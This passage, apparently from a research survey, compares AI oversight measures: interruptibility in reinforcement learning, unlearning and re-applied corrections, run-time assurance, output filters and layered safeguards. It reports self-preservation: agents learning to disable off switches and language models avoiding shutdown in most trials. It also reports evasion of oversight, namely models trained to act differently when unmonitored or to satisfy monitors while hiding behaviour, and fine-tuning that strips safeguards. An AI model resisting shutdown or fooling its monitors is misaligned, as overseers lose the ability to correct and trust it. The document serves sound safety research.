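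Designers face the same choice when they use a shield, a program that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. According to *RECREG* (2026), crediting the proposed action treats the interventions as part of the environment. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an agent that credits its unsafe choice with the reward for the safe replacement never has to learn to avoid it. The agent could then act dangerously if someone removed the shield. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the executed action, though *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that this may suit off-policy methods better than on-policy ones.

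### Limits of the proofs

The theorems describe what happens after unlimited training and require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who always interrupts in the same place can prevent this. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore the stop button with a probability that shrinks over time. One schedule they prove sufficient sets this probability to c/log t after t steps. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore the button about 7% of the time after a million steps.

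El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such schedules are slow because they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. If the operator tried less often, the button could become reliable sooner.

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. They don't apply to neural networks, which share weights between states. Even with a table, Langlois and Everitt had to use a fixed learning rate in the off-switch environment, because learning was too slow with the decreasing rate used in their proofs. With the fixed rate, some Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone.

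The guarantee can also fail when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is too close behind. Bob's car can learn to follow dangerously closely to keep Adam from braking, because the reward for going faster outweighs the penalty for being too close. Giving each car a method that is safe for a single agent doesn't prevent this. For agents that see only their own actions, El Mhamdi and colleagues restore a form of safe interruptibility by removing interrupted steps from the training data, provided that the agents can detect them.

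### Language models trained with policy gradients

Developers often train language models with policy gradients, which change the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. In a simple version, the model writes an answer y, receives a reward R, and changes each weight w by

w ← w + η · (R − b) · ∂ log π(y)/∂w,

where π(y) is the probability of the answer, b is the average reward for comparable answers and η is the step size. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

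If an operator sometimes replaces the model's answer, the effect again depends on which answer gets the credit. Suppose the training program credits the model's own answer with the reward that follows the override. If the override depends only on the prompt and that answer, the average update follows the gradient of the total reward, including the override's effect. The model should therefore adapt to the override, as it would with evolution strategies.

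Language model training may make this adaptation more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all training frameworks use a discount factor of 1. In the two-route example, both routes would then be worth 1 without an override, and an override would reduce the short route's value to 0.5. Since the detour's extra length would not reduce its value, even rare interruptions would make it the better route, unless the developer penalised length in some other way.

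The effect of crediting the replacement answer is less predictable. In a small experiment, Langlois and Everitt gave agents three options worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that tended to pick whichever option the policy made least likely. Evolution strategies learned to prefer the worst option, so the override often picked the best one, which earned them 0.55 on average. Q-learning always chose the best option and earned −0.46. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, split its choices between the best and middle options and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise explanation to future work.

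The earlier evidence on methods that search directly for a policy is also discouraging. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether these methods could easily be made safely interruptible. A2C, the policy-gradient agent that Leike and colleagues tested, learned to disable its off switch.

Limits on answer length provide the closest measurements in language models. During training, a program cuts off answers that are too long, and these usually receive no reward. In *PAEC* (2026), a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of answers at first, but the model gradually learned to exceed it less often. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that overall accuracy rose from the start of training, while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply during the first 100 steps. The model apparently learned to finish in time before it learned to answer better.

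Developers can reduce this pressure by leaving cut-off answers out of the update. When Skywork's developers did so, accuracy among finished answers kept rising. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that they didn't adopt the method because it brought no improvement later in training. Its effect on answer length is also uncertain. Models trained with it wrote longer answers in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), but *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found only a limited effect.

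Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding interrupted attempts can introduce its own bias. For example, if an operator stops a robot mainly when it is about to drop something, the remaining data will make the robot's technique look better than it is. A length limit is only a rough parallel to human oversight, because it ends an answer at a fixed point and doesn't replace an action that someone judged unsafe.

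Experiments on shutdown test a more relevant behaviour, but in models that have already finished training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that clearer instructions in a later study eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. These results don't show whether interruptions during training contributed to the avoidance.

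The learning rule is probably not the only influence. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that training could make models with certain implanted traits behave differently when unmonitored, even though the reward did not favor doing so.

No study since 2024 appears to have tested Langlois and Everitt's predictions directly by overriding a language model's actions during policy-gradient training. Researchers could do so with a task that has a short route with overrides and a longer route without them. They would train three copies of one model with the same overrides. Training would credit the model's own action in the first copy and the executed action in the second, and would leave out overridden attempts in the third. The share of attempts that take the longer route would show how far each copy had learned to avoid the override.

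## Oversight interventions compared by what the system can adapt to

How long an intervention lasts depends on which ways of compensating for the loss it leaves open. Those described so far depend on whether a spare pathway remains in the network, whether the loss creates an error signal once training resumes, who controls that training, and whether someone can supply the missing function from outside, for example in a prompt.

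The table applies these questions to six interventions. An effect is "measured" if an experiment found it in at least one system, "proved" if it follows mathematically from stated assumptions, and "inferred" if it is a conclusion from related results or from how the intervention works. External limits are rules that a separate program enforces on what a model receives, produces or does.

| Intervention | Spare pathway | Error signal | Control of training | Supply from outside |
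|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Often, through backup components (measured) | Yes, if the training data need the function (measured) | Anyone who trains the model can restore the function (measured) | Yes, if it fits in a prompt (inferred) |
| Joint ablation of a component and its backups | Fewer, but some may remain (measured) | Yes, if the training data need the function (inferred) | Anyone who trains the model can restore the function (inferred) | Yes, if it fits in a prompt (inferred) |
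| Unlearning | Often, since knowledge stays in the weights (measured) | Yes, on the removed material, and harmless text can also restore it (measured) | Anyone who trains the model can restore the knowledge (measured) | Yes, if it fits in a prompt (inferred) |
| Factual edits | Often, since the old fact stays in the weights (measured) | Not needed, since unrelated training can erase the edit (measured) | Anyone who trains the model can erase the edit, even by accident (measured) | Yes, a prompt can state the old fact (inferred) |
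| Data filtering | None for facts found only in the removed text (inferred) | Yes on hazardous text, but apparently not on ordinary text (measured) | Anyone with suitable data can teach the knowledge (measured) | Yes (measured) |
| External limits | Yes, the whole capability remains (inferred) | Depends on the learning rule (proved) | Training leaves the limit in place, but whoever runs the model can remove it (inferred) | The limit still applies (proved for some machines, inferred for language models) |

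Joint ablation, guided for example by conditional co-ablation, improves only the first answer. A model that has lost a component and all its backups could still relearn the function, as pruned models did.

Data filtering and external limits have opposite weaknesses. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning hazardous knowledge during long fine-tuning, but could still use a hazardous document when given one in the prompt. An external limit can block a dangerous answer wherever the knowledge came from, but the model keeps the capability, and removing the limit makes it available again.

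The third answer depends more on who holds the weights than on the intervention. A developer that keeps the weights can repair an intervention whenever training damages it.

### Re-applying a correction after training

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) presents K-FADE, a method that calculates a change in the weights that suppresses the forget set. The developer stores the change and adds it again after later training, which takes little compute.

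Each step of K-FADE changes the weights θ by

θ ← θ + η G⁻¹ ∇L_F.

L_F is a loss that rises as the forget-set answers become less likely, and η sets the step size. The matrix G estimates how much small changes in the weights would alter the model's predictions on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step smaller where those predictions are more sensitive. Suppose two weights are equally useful for forgetting, but the retain-set predictions are 100 times as sensitive to the first by this measure. If the weights don't interact, K-FADE moves the second weight 100 times as far. For a language model, the exact matrix would be far too large to store, so McKinney and colleagues approximate it.

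Eight such steps cut the accuracy of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, from 64.3% to 30.1% on WMDP's biology questions and from 44.7% to 27.7% on its cybersecurity questions. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. RMU produced similar scores, but K-FADE changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions only a little over half as much, by a standard measure.

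K-FADE did not make the unlearning durable, since nearly all of the biology accuracy returned after 200 fine-tuning updates. K-FADE withstood training on Wikipedia text better than the other methods tested, but not training on related biology papers.

Re-applying the change works as follows. Let θ₀ be the original weights, θᵤ the weights after unlearning and θ_f the weights after fine-tuning. The developer uses

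θ_f + (θᵤ − θ₀).

The weight change from unlearning can be stored and added to a fine-tuned model. If unlearning lowered a weight from 1.0 to 0.7 and fine-tuning raised it from 1.0 to 1.2, adding both changes to the original weight gives 0.9. Adding K-FADE's stored change lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, even in models fine-tuned directly on hazardous text. The effect was partial, but K-FADE's change worked better than those of RMU and another unlearning method.

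Gradient descent can respond only to losses that occur during training, so if the developer fine-tunes the uncorrected model and adds the stored correction afterward, nothing pushes the weights to compensate for it. The correction can still fail if fine-tuning moves the weights so far that the correction no longer suppresses the knowledge. McKinney and colleagues tested only short fine-tuning runs on one model, and none of their three datasets was designed to counteract a correction that the attacker expected.

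The developer must also keep control of the weights. If it offers fine-tuning as a service, it can train on a customer's data, add the correction and let the customer use the model without releasing the weights. Someone who has downloaded the model has no reason to add the correction, and McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE doesn't protect models with published weights.

### Limits enforced outside the learner

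When engineers can't verify a complex controller, they sometimes have a simpler one supervise it, an approach called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness during a turn. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Without having to determine why the pilot had stopped flying, an automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up.

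In a common form of run-time assurance, a monitor checks each command from the main controller. If the command would keep the machine in a safe set of states, the monitor lets it through. Otherwise a backup controller takes over.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a car travelling at speed v towards a wall at distance d can still stop if

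v²/(2a) ≤ d,

where a is its strongest braking. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres. A car 8 metres from the wall hasn't crashed, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore has to act earlier. If the car is 10.5 metres away and the driver wants to hold the same speed for another tenth of a second, the car would end up 9.5 metres from the wall, so the backup brakes now.

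This arrangement is useful against compensation because the guarantee doesn't depend on the main controller. The monitor checks every command even if that controller loses a component, learns a new strategy or recovers a removed skill. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers needn't repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes. However, the guarantee requires an accurate model of the machine. If a fault halves the car's braking, so that it needs 20 metres to stop instead of 10, a monitor still set for 10 will act too late.

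Engineers call the version with a switch to a backup controller the Simplex architecture. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, one simple and verified, the other fast but unverified. The system runs the fast program, which is allowed to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or alter any. If it finishes on time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, the system uses its answer. Otherwise the system uses the simple program's answer, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

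A machine's controller is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to test whether a command is right. Simplex tests only whether the machine could still be recovered after the command. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the simpler one can stabilise.

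Sha says engineers have to verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part or the switch, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works despite every fault the design allows for. The first property is especially important if the complex part can learn, because a learner that can alter the monitor, its sensors or the switch could adapt to the limit by removing it.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) later proved, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks that sometimes issued unsafe commands still avoided collisions between F-16s. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of such systems as restricting a learned controller's authority, because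 fully verifying the controller may be impossible.

### How learners adapt to a limit

A learner may adapt to an external limit by relying on it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents on tasks that included docking a simulated spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit. They tested each agent with the limit on and off. In a two-dimensional docking task, one group of agents trained under the limit succeeded 92% of the time with it on and 34% with it off.

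Agents did not always come to depend on the limit. Those trained to balance a pendulum did equally well with and without it. In a three-dimensional docking task, agents that lost a little reward each time the limit intervened succeeded 89% of the time with it and 92% without it. Hamilton and colleagues found that such penalties made dependence less likely, although in the two-dimensional task success still fell from 73% with the limit to 46% without it.

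Dependence on the limit is harmless while the limit stays on, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out. It becomes a risk if someone later removes the limit, believing the agent has learned to behave safely. Keeping the limit on permanently doesn't have to make the agent less effective at its task, since *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, an agent trained behind a suitable filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind.

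Safe interruptibility is instead about whether the agent learns to avoid being overridden. A Simplex system can remain safe even if the agent learns this, as long as the agent can't tamper with the monitor. An agent that avoids interventions by steering away from the boundary is doing what the designers want.

### Filters, access control and monitors

*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits for language models. Input filters use a separate classifier to block dangerous requests before they reach the model, and output filters check the model's answers before the user sees them. In Simplex terms, the classifier is the monitor and a refusal is the backup. Refusing is simple and usually safe, but the monitor's task is much harder than in the car. The car's safe set follows from its speed, distance and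 brakes, whereas no formula separates a dangerous explanation of virology from a useful one. The classifier therefore makes errors, and its protection is only statistical.

Access control can be stricter because it governs actions. Suppose an assistant can read email and make bank transfers. A program outside the model could label each message as trusted or untrusted, track which messages influenced a proposed transfer, and block the transfer if any of them were untrusted. Siddiqui and colleagues say such rules can provide firm guarantees, but only if the labels are correct. Working out which messages influenced an output can also take more computation than producing the output.

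A developer can also monitor a model without blocking anything, for instance by reading its written reasoning or measuring its activations. However, optimising a model against a monitor can teach it to satisfy the monitor while keeping the behaviour the monitor should detect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) raises this concern about training on a model's internal representations. This risk is another reason to keep at least one monitor out of the training signal, preferably an internal one that can reveal fault masking.

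### The case for several layers

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should combine controls on training data, on weights and on the deployed system. They call this goal capability control and distinguish it from alignment, which aims to make a model follow human intentions and values. Whether help is appropriate often depends on context, and users can exploit this by presenting a harmful request as educational. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, such as a ban on detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal.

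They mainly argue that the layers have different weaknesses. Data filtering has to identify nearly all the text that could teach a capability. Unlearning can work from a small sample of that text, but further training can reverse it. Neither of these layers reliably prevents a model from assembling dangerous answers from harmless facts, but filters on the deployed system can catch those answers.

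Some critics object that dangerous knowledge is so entangled with general knowledge that nobody can remove it without damaging the model. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that imperfect removal still makes misuse harder, and that most attackers have limited resources. As with tamper-resistant training, the value of imperfect removal depends on how much harder it makes misuse.

A more serious objection is that layers can fail together. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten safeguards each fail independently with probability 0.1, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together once in ten cases, so nine of the safeguards add nothing. Real safeguards probably fall between these extremes. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, 1% of those requests pass both. If the second filter misses half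 of what the first misses, 5% do.

In what they call an exploratory analysis, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods and judged that the three easiest to use, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. They studied methods for shaping a model's behaviour rather than the interventions in the table, but the same reasoning applies. Refusal training, unlearning and factual edits all depend on the model's weights, so one round of fine-tuning can weaken all three. It does not weaken an output filter that runs on a separate model. Software faults in nuclear control systems pose a similar problem because they affect every identical copy, and *GURU* (2026) reports that engineers' established defence is to use different designs.

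The combined defences in *Deep Ignorance* failed against an attacker who used fine-tuning and prompting together. That attacker had full access to the model, so the result is only weak evidence about combinations that include an external filter. Siddiqui and colleagues report no experiments on such combinations.

### Who can change the model

When only the developer can train and run the model, it can use all the layers. It can re-apply stored corrections and repeat its tests after each round of training. It can also withdraw a model. Casper and colleagues cite GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to an earlier version in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

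If customers can fine-tune the model through the developer's service, they choose the data, which may provide an error signal that restores what the developer removed. But the developer still holds the weights, so it can inspect the data, add a correction such as K-FADE's, and keep its filters around the fine-tuned model. Unlearning alone would be a poor safeguard here, because even harmless data can reverse it.

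Publishing the weights gives up most of these options. Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily disable any filter that comes with the model, and thousands of models fine-tuned to remove safeguards already exist. OpenAI can't recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. Only safeguards in the weights stay with the model, and Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them.

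Siddiqui and colleagues consider controlling the training data the most robust defence for published weights. However, Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and others that found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering out whole scientific fields works better than filtering out narrow topics or general tendencies, and that results depend on the details of the filter.

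If a model learns while in use, a removed function could return between two tests, even if the developer holds the weights, and a stored correction might soon need re-applying. If the correction stays in place while the model learns, any loss it causes can also become an error signal. An external limit suits this case better because it doesn't depend on the weights staying fixed.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, built a Simplex system for such a learner. In the traditional design, once the backup takes over, it keeps control permanently, but their system can retrain the neural controller during operation and later return control to it. They tested it on an obstacle-avoiding rover and an artificial pancreas. In both cases, designers can define unsafe states in measurable terms, such as a collision or a dangerous blood sugar level. A language model that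 learned from its users would need an equally clear boundary for its answers, and current filters only approximate one. For its actions, such as bank transfers, access rules could provide that boundary as long as the model couldn't change them.
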